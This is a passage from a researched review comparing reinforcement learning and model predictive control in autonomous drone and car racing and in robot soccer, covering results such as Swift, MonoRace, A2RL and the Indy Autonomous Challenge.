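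They then changed the controller's objective. MPCC++ lets the drone fly almost anywhere inside a tunnel that narrows at the gates, rather than pulling it strongly towards a path near each gate. The search chose the controller's eight settings by lap time, over 600 simulated trials of three laps each. The team also used real flight data to correct the model of the drone. MPCC++ averaged 5.38 seconds with this correction and 5.41 seconds without it, with no crashes in either case. The tunnel therefore seems to have made most of the difference, which fits Song and colleagues' argument about objectives but undercuts the idea that only RL can benefit from a better objective.

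MPCC++ flew cleanly in all ten flights, but its true success rate could still be as low as about 72%. The RL figures in the comparison are identical to those from 2023, so Krinner and colleagues probably didn't fly that policy again. They also ran MPCC++ on a desktop computer beside the track, and they acknowledge that it took much more engineering than RL.

Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, tested the missing combination, MPC with a gate-progress objective. Their controller generates 8,192 variations on its current commands, simulates each one, and averages the variations, giving far more weight to those with better results. This method works even when the objective has jumps. The controller took 17.16 seconds to fly three simulated laps of the Split-S track, compared with 17.43 for contouring control using the same sampling method and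 16.52 for the time-optimal plan. Contouring control was faster on two easier tracks.

Because the controller looked only 0.6 seconds ahead, it could steer toward the next gate and away from the current one when many of its predicted positions lay beyond the current gate. Zhao and colleagues had to add a penalty for straying near gates, which reintroduced some hand-designed guidance. On a real drone, the onboard computer could handle only 2,048 variations. The drone took 6.56 seconds on a small circular track, compared with 5.84 seconds for contouring control with a conventional solver. Neither comparison included an RL policy, so this work shows that MPC can use the objective, but not that doing so gives it RL's robustness.

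### Combining the two

A hybrid controller can learn its objective with RL and leave the short-term calculation to MPC. In *Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*, Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to set the weights of the MPC's objective at each step. The MPC then plans two steps ahead to choose the command. They trained the whole system with RL, rewarding progress through the gates, so it needs no reference path.

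On the physical track, the hybrid performed almost exactly like plain RL:

| Controller on the physical drone | Lap time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contouring control, tuned by hand (Song and colleagues) | 5.54 s | 50% |
| Contouring control, tuned automatically (Krinner and colleagues) | 5.67 s | 59% |
| MPCC++ (Krinner and colleagues) | 5.38 s | 100% |
| RL (Song and colleagues) | 5.35 s | 85% |
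| RL (Romero and colleagues) | 5.39 s | 86% |
| Hybrid of RL and MPC (Romero and colleagues) | 5.40 s | 88% |

The hybrid's advantage appeared in conditions it had not trained for. In a simulated dive, Romero and colleagues hit the drone with a gust whose force was 1.5 times the drone's weight. The hybrid completed 83% of these flights, plain RL 6.5% and trajectory tracking none. The hybrid also tolerated larger changes in the drone's mass. But training took 11.5 hours instead of 21 minutes, and each command took 13.5 milliseconds to compute instead of 0.5. In *CA-AC-MPC*, Buo, Cammarota and colleagues (2026) later cut both times substantially by moving the optimisation to a graphics processor, although they tested this only in simulation.

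Researchers still disagree about which approach is ahead. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) credits contouring methods with comparable lap times and more consistent flights, and extends MPC to learn from earlier laps. *Race to Recovery* (2026), which covers cars as well as drones, calls RL the strongest demonstrated approach at the limit of handling. On the Split-S track, RL leads MPCC++ by 0.03 seconds, much less than the variation between laps, and MPCC++ has the better safety record. RL's clearer advantage is that it takes less computation to run and needs less engineering. A trained network can compute a command in half a millisecond, and nobody has to design a tunnel or run a solver in flight.

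## How have autonomous drones fared against champion pilots?

In the controller tests on the Split-S track, motion-capture cameras supplied the drone's position. A human pilot has only the video from a camera on the drone, so races against pilots also test whether a drone can work out its own position at full speed. In 2019 the best autonomous drones took nearly twice as long as a professional pilot. Autonomous drones have since beaten several champions, but a champion won the human-versus-AI final in Abu Dhabi in January 2026.

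### From AlphaPilot to Swift

In 2019 Lockheed Martin and the Drone Racing League ran AlphaPilot, a series of four events with standardised drones and a $1 million prize. A team from TU Delft won with an average speed of 6.8 metres per second and a peak of 9.2, according to Bahnam and colleagues. Kaufmann and colleagues report that the top two teams still took almost twice as long as a professional pilot to complete the track.

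Swift, the University of Zurich's drone, beat three champion pilots in 2022, and the team published the results in 2023. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre course with seven gates, and the pilots had a week to practise. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, the 2019 Drone Racing League champion. It won four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta, who had twice won the MultiGP International Open World Cup, and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper, three times the Swiss champion. It also recorded the fastest race time, half a second faster than Vanover's best.

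Luck could explain Swift's overall score of 15 wins to 10. If the races are independent, two equally good racers would produce a split at least that uneven about 42% of the time. The evidence for Swift's speed is stronger, because its lap times were lower on average and less variable over hundreds of laps. It took off 120 milliseconds sooner than the pilots on average and made tighter turns. In the Split-S manoeuvre, the pilots were faster at the beginning and end but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that pilots plan only about one gate ahead, while RL can optimise over a longer stretch.

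Swift lost only two races because it was slower. It lost four by hitting a gate, in addition to the four collisions with an opponent mentioned earlier. A human pilot can crash at full speed and keep flying if the drone still works, but Swift had no training in recovering from a crash.

Swift raced using its own sensors, but its training depended on the motion-capture system in the hall. An early policy flew the course while the cameras recorded the drone's true position. The researchers compared these recordings with Swift's position estimates and the simulator's predictions, and built statistical models of both kinds of error. They then added these models to the simulator and trained the policy further, which exposed it to the errors it would meet in the race. The errors depend on the track, drone, sensors and surroundings, so a new venue would probably need new recordings.

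### The 2025 tournament in Abu Dhabi

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) and the Drone Champions League, which organised the Abu Dhabi race, banned motion capture and did not let teams measure the track precisely. The track had 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide, and each run was two laps. The Delft team's system, MonoRace, navigated with a single camera, whereas Swift had used a stereo pair as well as a forward-looking camera.

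The team had several networks to choose from and named each after its best time in whole seconds, so M16 had finished in just over 16. These were its heats against the three world champions on 11 and 12 April:

| Round | Opponent | Network | Drone's time | Pilot's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | Vicent | M17 | 17.18 s | None |
| Semi-final | Killian Rousseau | M16 | 16.59 s | None |
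| Final | Yuki | M16 | None | None |

The drone's fastest run was in the semi-final, at 16.56 seconds by its onboard timing. Bahnam and colleagues report that Delft won the final, but they don't explain how the organisers chose a winner when neither side had a time. In Swift's races, if both drones crashed, the one that got farther won, and Abu Dhabi may have had a similar rule.

The heats are good evidence that the drone was faster, but much weaker evidence that it was more dependable. The best human time in the published heats was 19.14 seconds, from the race for third place, about 2.5 seconds slower than the drone's best. But the drone recorded no time in the final, so Yuki would presumably have won by repeating the 20.74 seconds recorded in the semi-final. The pilots may have taken extra risks to keep up with a faster opponent, though the results can't confirm this. Against slower drones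 they could be careful. Rousseau and Yuki knocked out two other autonomous entries with times of 24.07 and 23.06 seconds, which were enough because neither drone finished.

The Delft team faced the same choice between speed and safety when it picked a network, and it had to give up some safety to outpace the pilots. M23 was the reliable network with the 88.4% success rate, and most of its failures came from hardware or development problems. But its best time was over 23 seconds, slower than any human time in the semi-final or the race for third place. M17 was about six seconds faster and finished five of its seven flights. The team had made its slower networks safer partly by capping the reward for progress, so a drone earned no extra reward for flying faster than a set speed.

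### How MonoRace works

From camera to motors, MonoRace has six steps, of which two are learned:

1. **Cropping (engineered).** The software predicts where the next gates will appear in each picture and keeps only that region, shrinking it if a gate is close. On the team's three fastest successful flights, it found 36% more gate corners this way than by shrinking the whole picture.
2. **Gate segmentation (learned).** A neural network marks the pixels that belong to a gate. It trained on a mixture of real and synthetic pictures, with seven synthetic ones for each real one. The team made the synthetic pictures by distorting images of gates and pasting them onto backgrounds such as warehouses and car parks.
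3. **Corner finding (engineered).** A program fits straight lines to the edges of the marked area and takes the points where they cross as corners. A ragged patch in the network's output therefore does little harm. The program also discards corners that don't fit the pattern it expects from the map.
4. **Position (engineered).** The software calculates the drone's position from the corners and the map. If it sees two gates, it uses both, which makes it easier to tell whether the drone has turned or moved sideways.
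5. **State estimation (engineered).** The Kalman filter adds the motion sensors' readings and allows for the delay in processing each picture.
6. **Control (learned).** The small network described earlier commands the motors directly, with no conventional controller in between. It can take a motor from zero to full power in two milliseconds.

The engineered parts needed a lot of work before the learned controller could fly at full speed. Hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times the acceleration of gravity. This made its readings badly wrong, so the position estimate drifted and the drone crashed. The team added a check that calculates the expected acceleration from the motor speeds and a model of the drone. If the sensor reading differs from this value by more than 22 metres per second squared, the filter that estimates position uses the calculated value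 instead.

M17 crashed in two of its four flights without this correction and completed all three flights with it. Seven flights are too few to measure the improvement, but the team also ran the corrected filter on data from a crash. Unlike the original filter's estimate, the corrected one showed the drone heading for the gate it hit.

The camera's long cables also bent under high thrust and picked up electrical interference, which corrupted 8% to 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. The drone could still complete both laps with half its images corrupted, because the software rejected bad measurements and relied on the motion sensors between good ones. On the flight with 75% corruption, it flew more than 25 metres without a valid image and passed through one gate before it hit the next.

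Without motion capture, the team also needed another way to calibrate the camera. The camera sat on a flexible mount, and its angle shifted after crashes and repairs. An error of two degrees in that angle shifts the estimated position of a gate 10 metres away by about 35 centimetres, nearly half the distance from the centre of the opening to its edge.

To correct the angle, the team flew the course with one of its safer networks and recorded the pictures. A program then used the map and the estimated flight path to calculate where each gate should have appeared, and compared that with where the segmentation network had found it. It scored the match as

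overlap = area that both gate shapes cover ÷ area that either covers

The program used only 40 trials to search for the camera angles with the best average overlap, where 1 is a perfect match. In a test on real flight data, the team started with each angle two degrees off. The search raised the overlap from 0.64 to 0.78 and brought the angles to within about one degree of those from a conventional calibration.

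The method and the corner finder both depend on knowing the exact shape of the gates. Bahnam and colleagues point out that human pilots can adapt to gates of other shapes without training.

### A rival with the same drone

One of the drones the pilots eliminated came from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). It used the same supplied hardware as Delft's drone but followed a planned trajectory with model predictive control (MPC), as Azhari, Han and colleagues (2025) describe in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing*. It came third in the main time trial, which Delft won.

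| | TU Delft | KAIST |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Trained network | Planned trajectory and MPC |
| Commands | To the motors, 500 a second | To a conventional low-level controller, 200 a second |
| Pictures used | 90 a second | 30 a second |
| Position between gates | Motion sensors and a model of the drone | Motion sensors and visual features of the hall |
| Top speed on the track | 101.6 km/h | 43.2 km/h in its best time-trial run |
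| Best time for two laps | 16.56 s | 36.8 s |

Delft was more than twice as fast, but the table lists too many differences to attribute the gap to RL. KAIST's position estimates may have been just as important as its controller. The organisers had surrounded the arena with matte curtains, which gave the drone few visual features to track. In tests on recorded flights from three tracks, KAIST's position error averaged 1.04 metres with visual tracking alone and 0.56 metres after the software used sightings of gates to correct it. A drone 30 centimetres wide that flies through the centre of a gate has only about 60 centimetres to spare on each side.

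The KAIST team planned cautious flights that kept the gates in view, and Azhari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not push the drone to its physical limits. In the final, the team raised the planned top speed from about 12 to 14 metres per second. The first lap was a second faster, but the drone strayed farther from its path and hit a gate early in the second lap. The team's model predictive controller also used a model without air drag, which matters more at high speed.

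A fair comparison of the controllers would run both on the same position estimates. The race shows that Delft's whole system was much better than KAIST's, but the Split-S experiments are better evidence about the controllers.

### What do instruments on the training track add?

Drones with planned trajectories can also fly much faster than KAIST's did. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) tested one at the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi against Minchan Kim, a world champion from South Korea. Trained networks found the gates, but the drone used model predictive control (MPC) to follow a time-optimal plan. Kim's drone had the same weight and motors, with lead ballast in place of the computer.

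The team first raced in the arena where it had developed the system, which let it use motion capture to check and tune the drone's state estimation and control. It then moved to a hangar without motion capture and set up a close copy of Swift's track. The team still trained the vision networks on pictures from the hangar, but it had no precise record of the drone's flights there for tuning the rest of the system.

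| Venue and racer | Average lap | Fastest lap | Laps | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, drone using motion capture | 4.44 s | 4.39 s | 21 | 0 |
| Arena, drone using its own sensors | 4.65 s | 4.40 s | 6 | 0 |
| Arena, Kim | 4.71 s | 3.84 s | 196 | 5 |
| Hangar, drone using its own sensors | 6.02 s | 5.92 s | 45 | 4 |
| Hangar, Kim | 5.80 s | 5.05 s | 63 | 2 |

Using its own sensors, the drone was about 1% faster than Kim on average in the arena but about 4% slower in the hangar. Its lead in the arena depended on one lap that took Kim 15.75 seconds. Without that lap, his average falls to about 4.65 seconds, the same as the drone's, and the drone's loss relative to Kim from the arena to the hangar is about 4% of the lap time.

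Even that figure assumes that the change of track favoured neither side, which is doubtful. The arena had a sharp hairpin and a spiral, while the hangar had gentler curves, changing sunlight and a less precise map of the gates. The rise in crashes is also weak evidence about the effect of the missing instruments, because three of the drone's four crashes in the hangar were collisions with Kim. The effect of using onboard sensors on speed is easier to isolate, since the drone flew the same arena with both setups. Its average lap was 0.21 seconds (about 5%) slower with onboard sensors, although this is based on only six laps.

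In the 2023 Swift paper, Kaufmann and colleagues found that no traditional method had lap times competitive with Swift or with world champions, even with motion capture. TII's drone has since come within 4% of a world champion's average without motion capture. Kim's fastest laps still beat the drone's by 0.56 seconds in the arena and 0.87 seconds in the hangar. The drone was more consistent, with a standard deviation in the hangar of 0.06 seconds against Kim's 0.40.

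### The January 2026 final

Kim met TII's team again in the human-versus-AI final of A2RL's second season, a best-of-nine match that left less to chance than the single heats of 2025. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, reports that Kim often let the drone take an early lead and flew clean laps while he waited for it to crash. With the score at 4–4, Kim pushed harder from the start of the ninth heat. The drone clipped a gate and failed to recover, and Kim won the match.

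Aaesha Al Shehhi, a senior researcher on the TII team, attributed the difference to Kim's ability to recover. He fell during the match and continued, which the drone could not do. She added that unfamiliar lighting can affect the drone's camera, and that disturbance from a nearby drone can disrupt its sensors enough to make it lose control. Kim also complained of turbulence from his opponent, but he could adjust to it.

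A 5–4 result doesn't establish whether Kim or the drone was better. If the heats were independent, it is consistent with Kim having anywhere from a 21% to an 86% chance of winning each one. It also doesn't overturn Delft's victory, which involved a different pilot and a different autonomous drone. Delft did compete that season and won a race between several autonomous drones, according to City AM's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*.

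The order of these events is easy to get wrong because *Science Robotics* did not publish the MonoRace paper until 14 October 2026. In coverage that day, *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) dated the race to November 2025, but the Delft team's own paper dates it to April 2025, nine months before Kim's win.

### The AI Grand Prix

All of these drones had a map of the gates. The AI Grand Prix, which the US defence company Anduril runs with the Drone Champions League and other partners, has tested how well drone software copes with an unfamiliar course without a map. It has no human pilots, so it can't show how drones compare with champions.

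*Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition* (Troha, 2026) reports that about 3,000 teams took part in the virtual qualifying rounds of the AI Grand Prix. Fifteen went on to a semi-final in California, and ten of those qualified for the final in Ohio. Under the competition's *Official Rules*, every team flies the same drone and may not modify it. Teams may use generative AI tools to write their software if they disclose it. The prizes are a share of $500,000 and a job offer from Anduril for one eligible member of the winning team.

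In the semi-final, nobody knew beforehand exactly where the gates would be, as Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, an article for the Czech site Lupa.cz. Each drone had to find the gates and plan its own route using one camera, without satellite positioning or lidar. Each team had four drones and was out if it wrecked them all.

A team from Kazakhstan flew its drone at full speed and crashed into the frame of the first gate. The Czech team Remānguys flew far more cautiously. Its drone found one gate, approached it and flew through before looking for the next. Štěpán Kaiser, the team's chief executive, compared it to a robot vacuum cleaner moving around a flat. Remānguys finished ninth and qualified, with two of its four drones still working.

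This account comes from one team, which finished near the bottom of the qualifiers, so the leaders may have been much faster. Still, a drone that flew like a vacuum cleaner reached the last ten of about 3,000 teams, which suggests that few teams' drones could yet both fly fast and find their own way. Brejlová's account doesn't say which kind of controller each team used, so the result isn't evidence for either learned or engineered control.

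The final may be easier in one respect, because the rules let finalists practise on the actual course before race day. Drone Champions League announced that it would be a live head-to-head race in Columbus, Ohio, in November 2026. Brejlová wrote after the semi-final that the final was less than a month away. As of 5 December, there appeared to be no reports that it had taken place.

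## What kind of software wins full-size driverless car races?

The best-documented winner of a full-size driverless car race runs mostly on hand-engineered software. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) won the main car race in Abu Dhabi in 2024 and 2025. TUM's account of its 2024 car says that people wrote and tuned the software that steers, brakes and accelerates, and the only neural network it describes helps detect other cars. On model cars, however, RL policies have beaten good engineered controllers, and one has beaten an expert driver. The most likely reason for the difference is that grip changes a lot on a real racetrack and mistakes there are expensive.

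### Two series with identical cars

The Indy Autonomous Challenge, founded in 2019, gives university teams identical cars so that they compete on software. It started on oval tracks. In its passing contests, two cars take turns attacking and defending over rounds that get progressively harder. Indy Autonomous Challenge (2026) reports six of these contests between 2022 and mid-2026, all on ovals.

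A2RL, which also runs the Abu Dhabi drone races, held its first car event in April 2024 at the Yas Marina Formula One circuit. Eight teams competed for $2.25 million. The organisers supplied modified Dallara single-seaters, each with 550 horsepower, three lidars, four radars and seven cameras. Official sessions began on cold tyres and teams could not touch the car during them, so the software had to cope with changing grip as the tyres warmed up.

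As with the Delft and KAIST drones, races between identical cars compare whole systems and can't isolate the controller.

### How TUM's 2024 car worked

*Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister et al., 2026) describes software that does much of its work before the race. An optimal-control program calculates the fastest line around the track, given limits on how hard the car can accelerate, brake and turn. In some corners, the real car strayed from this line by a similar amount on every lap, so the team moved the track edges in the program to compensate.

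The acceleration limits come from a map of local grip. Grip commonly varies by 50% around a racetrack because of dust, debris and rubber on the surface. The team divided the track into small cells and gave each one a multiplier, θ:

highest acceleration allowed in the cell = θ × highest acceleration in the baseline model

Suppose the baseline model allows 20 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration, about what the car reached on its fastest lap. A car taking a corner of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. With a radius of 80 metres and θ = 1, the top speed is √(20 × 80), or 40 metres per second. If θ is 0.81, the limit drops to 16.2 metres per second squared and the top speed to 36 metres per second. (The baseline limit also depends on speed, which this example ignores.) The lower speed adds about a third of a second to a 90-degree corner. With a single cautious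 limit for the whole track, the car would lose that time even in corners with plenty of grip.

A low θ can also mean that the controller handles a corner badly. The team began with cautious values and raised them corner by corner after test runs. In a sense the system learned from experience, though people made the adjustments. Hoffmann and colleagues say this took significant manual effort and that the car should eventually build the map itself.

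Satellite positioning is unreliable on several parts of the track, so the car's Kalman filter also uses motion sensors, wheel speeds, an optical speed sensor, and lidar and radar scans that the software matches to a stored 3D map.

The learned part of the software detects other cars. The software first cuts each combined lidar scan from about 200,000 points to 4,000, and a neural network then detects cars in the remaining points in about 20 milliseconds. Even detection doesn't rely entirely on training, because a conventional program that groups nearby points does the same job in parallel, and another handles the radar.

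The software predicts one path for each rival, mostly by assuming that the rival will keep its current position relative to the racing line and the edge of the track. The planner then generates many possible trajectories for the next four seconds. It discards any that turn too tightly, leave the track, break a speed limit or clearly exceed the grip map's limits. It scores the rest on six weighted penalties, including distance from the racing line and risk of collision, and picks the one with the lowest total.

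Finally, a tracking controller follows the chosen trajectory, using a form of MPC that keeps the car inside a narrow tube around the plan even when the model is slightly wrong. Simpler controllers turn its output into steering, throttle and braking, with anti-lock brakes and traction control as safeguards.

One improvement to this controller shows how much expert knowledge went into the system. Braking and cornering share a tyre's grip. TUM's earlier controller modelled the combined limit as a diamond, and the 2024 version used an octagon. If the true limit is a circle, a car braking at half its maximum still has 87% of its cornering force available. The diamond allows 50%, and a regular octagon allows 79%. Hoffmann and colleagues report that the change significantly improved their lap time.

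The car's best lap before the event took 118.985 seconds, the second fastest of any team. It was eventually less than 10% slower than Daniil Kvyat, a former Formula One driver. In a two-car contest, it crashed into a rival that braked earlier than the software had predicted. It started third in the four-car final. A model of tyre temperature, combined with the grip map, let it drive faster than its rivals on cold tyres, and it overtook to win.

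### When the fastest car didn't win

The November 2025 final had six cars and 20 laps. TUM started first, but Unimore, from the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, soon overtook it. TUM's team leader, Markus Lienkamp, said they had expected this. Unimore had been getting faster on cold tyres, while TUM's algorithms kept its car from pushing harder because "we wanted to be a bit safe" (quoted in Autosport's sponsored article *A2RL Season 2 Finals show a lot can happen in a short time*, 2025).

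About halfway through, Unimore caught the last-placed car, Constructor, and hit it. Autosport reports that Constructor had stopped in a corner and Unimore clipped it while trying to avoid it. According to Dubai Eye 103.8's *Abu Dhabi hosts world’s first six-car autonomous Grand Final*, Unimore ran into the back of Constructor while trying to overtake. TUM took the lead and won its second title, although Unimore had set the fastest lap.

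Before the final, TUM's car also raced Kvyat. The AI car had a ten-second head start and crossed the line first, but Kvyat was faster, with a lap time of 57.5 seconds against the AI's 59.13 (TUM, 2025). At that difference, he could have made up about 16 seconds over the ten laps of the chase, so the finishing order is weak evidence of who would win an even race. According to Autosport, he closed most of the gap early and then stayed just behind. Lienkamp said in Khaleej Times' *Human vs AI at Yas Marina* (2025) that the format was meant to show raw pace, not overtaking.

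TUM described the AI's performance as on a par with a professional driver's, which is generous. A deficit of 1.6 seconds a lap would add up to about 33 seconds over a 20-lap race, more than half a lap. Still, the gap to Kvyat has narrowed considerably since 2024, from just under 10% to 2.8%. Percentages give a fairer comparison than seconds because the 2025 race used a shorter layout.

A slower car also won A2RL's first race abroad, at Imola in Italy on 5 September 2026. TUM dropped out with a technical problem before the start. Unimore led and set the fastest lap before a fault suddenly slowed it. PoliMOVE, from the Polytechnic University of Milan, was less than a second behind and ran into it, as Awan (2026) reports in *A2RL holds Europe’s first multi-car autonomous race at Imola*. Kinetiz, a team from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, won after qualifying fourth, 2.936 seconds slower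 than Unimore.

In testing at Imola, the fastest autonomous lap was within 0.85 seconds of a benchmark lap by the Super Formula driver Juju Noda, according to NTU Singapore's *Singapore team wins world’s first multi-car autonomous race in Europe* (2026). The gap is less than 1%, though the benchmark isn't necessarily the fastest lap a person could drive.

In both races, the team with the fastest lap lost because of a collision. Two races are a small sample, but they give teams good reason to choose a more dependable controller over a faster one, at least when other cars are on the track.

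Time trials reward speed more directly. At Laguna Seca in California in July 2025, PoliMOVE's joint team with Michigan State University won the Indy Autonomous Challenge time trial with a best lap of 1:29.790. Purdue University came second with 1:30.567. Newcomer Caltech set some of the fastest early laps, then spun and crashed, according to Telematics Wire's *Caltech’s self driving IndyCar delivers strong debut at Laguna Seca road course*.

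On 3 September 2026, Purdue won the time trial in 1:27.731, about two seconds faster than the previous year's winner. Unimore beat Purdue in the series' first passing contest on a road course. A faculty adviser said in Purdue University's *Purdue AI Racing team sets track record at Laguna Seca* that there were no accidents that day.

It is less clear how closely the other winners' software resembles TUM's 2024 design. Kinetiz's software covers the same main jobs, from localisation to control, but the race reports don't specify whether any of its controllers were trained. The same is true of Purdue's and Unimore's. TUM made a new controller for 2025, but Lienkamp didn't say what kind. The claim that engineered control wins these races therefore rests mainly on one well-described car, along with researchers' remarks that RL is still uncommon in the field.

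### Learned drivers in a game and on model cars

RL first beat top racing drivers in a video game. Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent developed by Sony, outraced champion players of Gran Turismo in work published in 2022. The agent trained and raced in the same game, so it faced no reality gap, the difference between a simulator and the real world. It could practise on the same tyres it would race on, and crashes did no real damage.

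On physical model cars, engineered controllers stayed ahead for longer. Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, report what they believe is the first RL policy to beat an expert driver in radio-controlled car racing. The driver had finished fifth in the Polish indoor championship and had two hours to practise. Each competitor drove 20 laps of a 17-metre track with a one-eighth-scale car:

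| Driver | Fastest clean lap | Average lap |
|---|---|---|
| RL policy | 5.561 s | 5.768 s |
| MPC | 5.639 s | 5.804 s |
| Expert human | 5.847 s | 5.939 s |
| RL trained without actuator delays | 6.430 s | 6.785 s |

The policy's lead over the human is fairly convincing, although the track was more slippery than the ones the driver was used to. Its lead over MPC is unconvincing because the averages differ by 0.036 seconds, less than the uncertainty from lap-to-lap variation, and MPC strayed off the track less. This MPC used the same model of the car as the RL simulator and also tried to maximise progress along the track, so the near tie fits the drone experiments, in which RL's main advantage came from a better objective.

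The bottom row shows how much depended on the simulator. The motor and steering respond to commands after a short delay, and a policy trained without this delay was about a second slower per lap. The researchers had fitted their simulator to 36 minutes of real driving, and they also relied on motion capture.

In *RLPP*, Ghignone, Baumann and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2025) tried the harder version, in which the model car has to work out its own position. They used *residual* RL, which adds a learned correction to the commands of an engineered controller. That controller was pure pursuit, a simple formula that steers towards a point further along a planned path. The learned correction cut pure pursuit's average lap from 14.35 to 13.60 seconds, but the two best engineered controllers were still about 7% faster. They trained the policy in simulation and had to scale its corrections down to 55%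 before the real car could complete ten laps.

Later that year, the same group beat the engineered controllers by training on the real car. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues, 2025) started from a stronger engineered controller called MAP, which follows a planned line and accounts for tyre slip. A learned policy could adjust the steering slightly and add up to 2 metres per second to the speed. If the car left the track or pointed too far away from the planned line, MAP took over and brought it back. After 20 to 33 minutes of practice on one battery, the best lap time fell by 11%, from 10.41 to 9.26 seconds. A policy that learned without any engineered controller also beat MAP, but needed 82 minutes.

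The learned policy was faster but less dependable. MAP completed its 20 laps on each track without leaving it, while the learned policy sometimes cut corners. On a second track, with no further training, one of three trained policies beat MAP, but the other two left the track so often that the team stopped the tests. The policies had learned one track well, so they are learned specialists with an engineered base.

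### Why hasn't this carried over to full-size cars?

The risk of a crash is an obvious reason not to train on the real car. Hildisch and colleagues' car could run off the track, recover and continue learning. But Hoffmann and colleagues raised their speeds first in slow corners and corners with large run-off areas, because an accident costs money, takes up testing time and strains parts that may fail later. The objection is weaker for training in simulation, where a crash damages nothing. The first real laps are still risky, but so are those of a new engineered controller.

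Track time is scarce too. TUM had two months with its car in 2024, and the teams at Imola had nine days. Extra track time clearly helps. Purdue University's *Indy Autonomous Challenge is AI Racing at its Best* (2025) reports that Purdue's best lap at Laguna Seca fell from 1:38 to 1:30.567 during the 2025 event. But the model-car methods needed only about half an hour of real driving, so a shortage of hours can't be the whole explanation. The kind of driving also matters. Czechmanowski and colleagues had an expert slide the car in as many ways as possible to collect data for their simulator, and few teams would want to do that with a racing car at 250 kilometres per hour.

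Tyres make the problem harder because grip on a full-size track can vary by 50% from place to place and also changes with tyre temperature. Czechmanowski and colleagues trained their chosen policy with friction varying by a standard deviation of only 2%, and found that more variation made laps slower. The policy had no memory, so it couldn't work out the current grip from how the car had just responded, and had to learn one style of driving that was safe for every level of grip it met in training.

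Engineered controllers have to handle the same tyres, though. TUM measured grip and temperature and gave the results to its planner, and a team could give the same information to a learned policy. Tyres are therefore a good reason why a policy from a model car wouldn't work on a full-size one, but they don't rule out learning altogether.

Habit probably partly explains which software teams race. TUM's 2024 software extended what the team had built for the Indy Autonomous Challenge, which it won in 2021. Replacing a working controller two months before a race would have been risky. This evidence is circumstantial, because a team may also keep a design simply because it wins.

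The most convincing explanation is that errors in simulated tyre grip lead to worse crashes at full size. If a simulator overestimates grip, a model car slides off the track and can be run again, but a full-size car may be wrecked and miss the race. Limited track time also leaves teams fewer chances to find the error safely.

None of these obstacles is absolute. *Race to Recovery* reports that learned drift control has reached full-size vehicles, and that recent work increasingly combines learning with physical models. Drifting keeps the tyres sliding beyond their peak grip, where they are especially hard to model. But a car can drift well without being able to lap quickly or avoid rivals, so this doesn't show that a learned controller would win a race.

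Nobody appears to have published a direct test. Such a test would replace the planner and tracking controller in TUM's car with an RL policy, keep the same position estimates, and compare the two systems' lap times and crashes on cold and warm tyres.

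## Which parts of robot soccer has learning taken over?

Learning has taken over much of how humanoid soccer robots see and most of how they move, but little of how they play as a team. In 2026 the leading teams used trained networks to find the ball, walk and kick. People still wrote the rules for which robot goes for the ball and where its teammates stand. In TUM's racing car, by contrast, people also wrote the code for steering and braking.

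### The leagues

RoboCup is a yearly competition for autonomous robots that began in 1997 with the aim of beating the human world champions by 2050. Some of its soccer leagues exist only in simulation. In the Small Size League, a central computer controls a team of wheeled robots and tracks them with cameras above the field. Humanoid robots have a harder job because each one must rely on its own sensors and stay upright.

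RoboCup used to have two humanoid competitions. In the Standard Platform League, every team used the same small robot, for many years the NAO. In the Humanoid League, teams could build their own robots in kid, teen and adult sizes. The two merged in 2026, according to the RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League's *Results 2026* (2026). The new league has Small, Middle and Large divisions, each with limits on the robots' height and weight.

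A soccer robot's software has roughly four layers:

| Layer | For most of RoboCup's history | Leading teams in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Hand-written colour and line detection | Trained networks find objects, and engineered filters estimate position |
| Walking and kicking | Hand-designed foot movements with tuned settings | Policies trained with RL |
| Individual decisions | Hand-written rules | Mostly rules, with some learned approaches and shots |
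| Team play | Hand-written roles and tactics | Still hand-written |

### Seeing

For years, the humanoid leagues used an orange ball that a program could find by its colour. Today's balls look like ordinary footballs, so trained networks are much more useful for finding them.

B-Human, a joint team of the University of Bremen and the German AI research centre DFKI, still combines hand-written code with learned networks. Its *Software Survey 2026* (2026) describes the vision system the team developed for the NAO robot. A conventional program scans lines of the image for possible balls, and a small neural network picks out the real one and locates its centre. Other networks find the field's border and the other robots.

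The software then uses geometry to convert an object's position in the picture into a distance. It works out the camera's height and angle from the robot's joints and motion sensors, and usually assumes that the object is on the ground. B-Human's new robots can kick a ball a metre into the air, so the team planned to estimate the ball's flight in three dimensions (Röfer, Laue and colleagues, *Team Description for RoboCup 2026*, 2026). B-Human still uses an engineered method to locate the robot on the field, which keeps several guesses of its position, each with its own Kalman filter.

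### Walking and kicking

To program a traditional walk, an engineer writes a path for each foot and adjusts the step length, timing and joint angles until the robot stops falling over. B-Human's NAO software had hand-set speed limits, which it lowered for robots with worn joints.

Google DeepMind compared scripted and learned movement on the same robot. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a humanoid 51 centimetres tall to play one against one. They trained it in two stages:

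1. They trained one policy to get up from the ground, with some hand-designed poses as a guide, and another to score against an opponent that fell over almost immediately.
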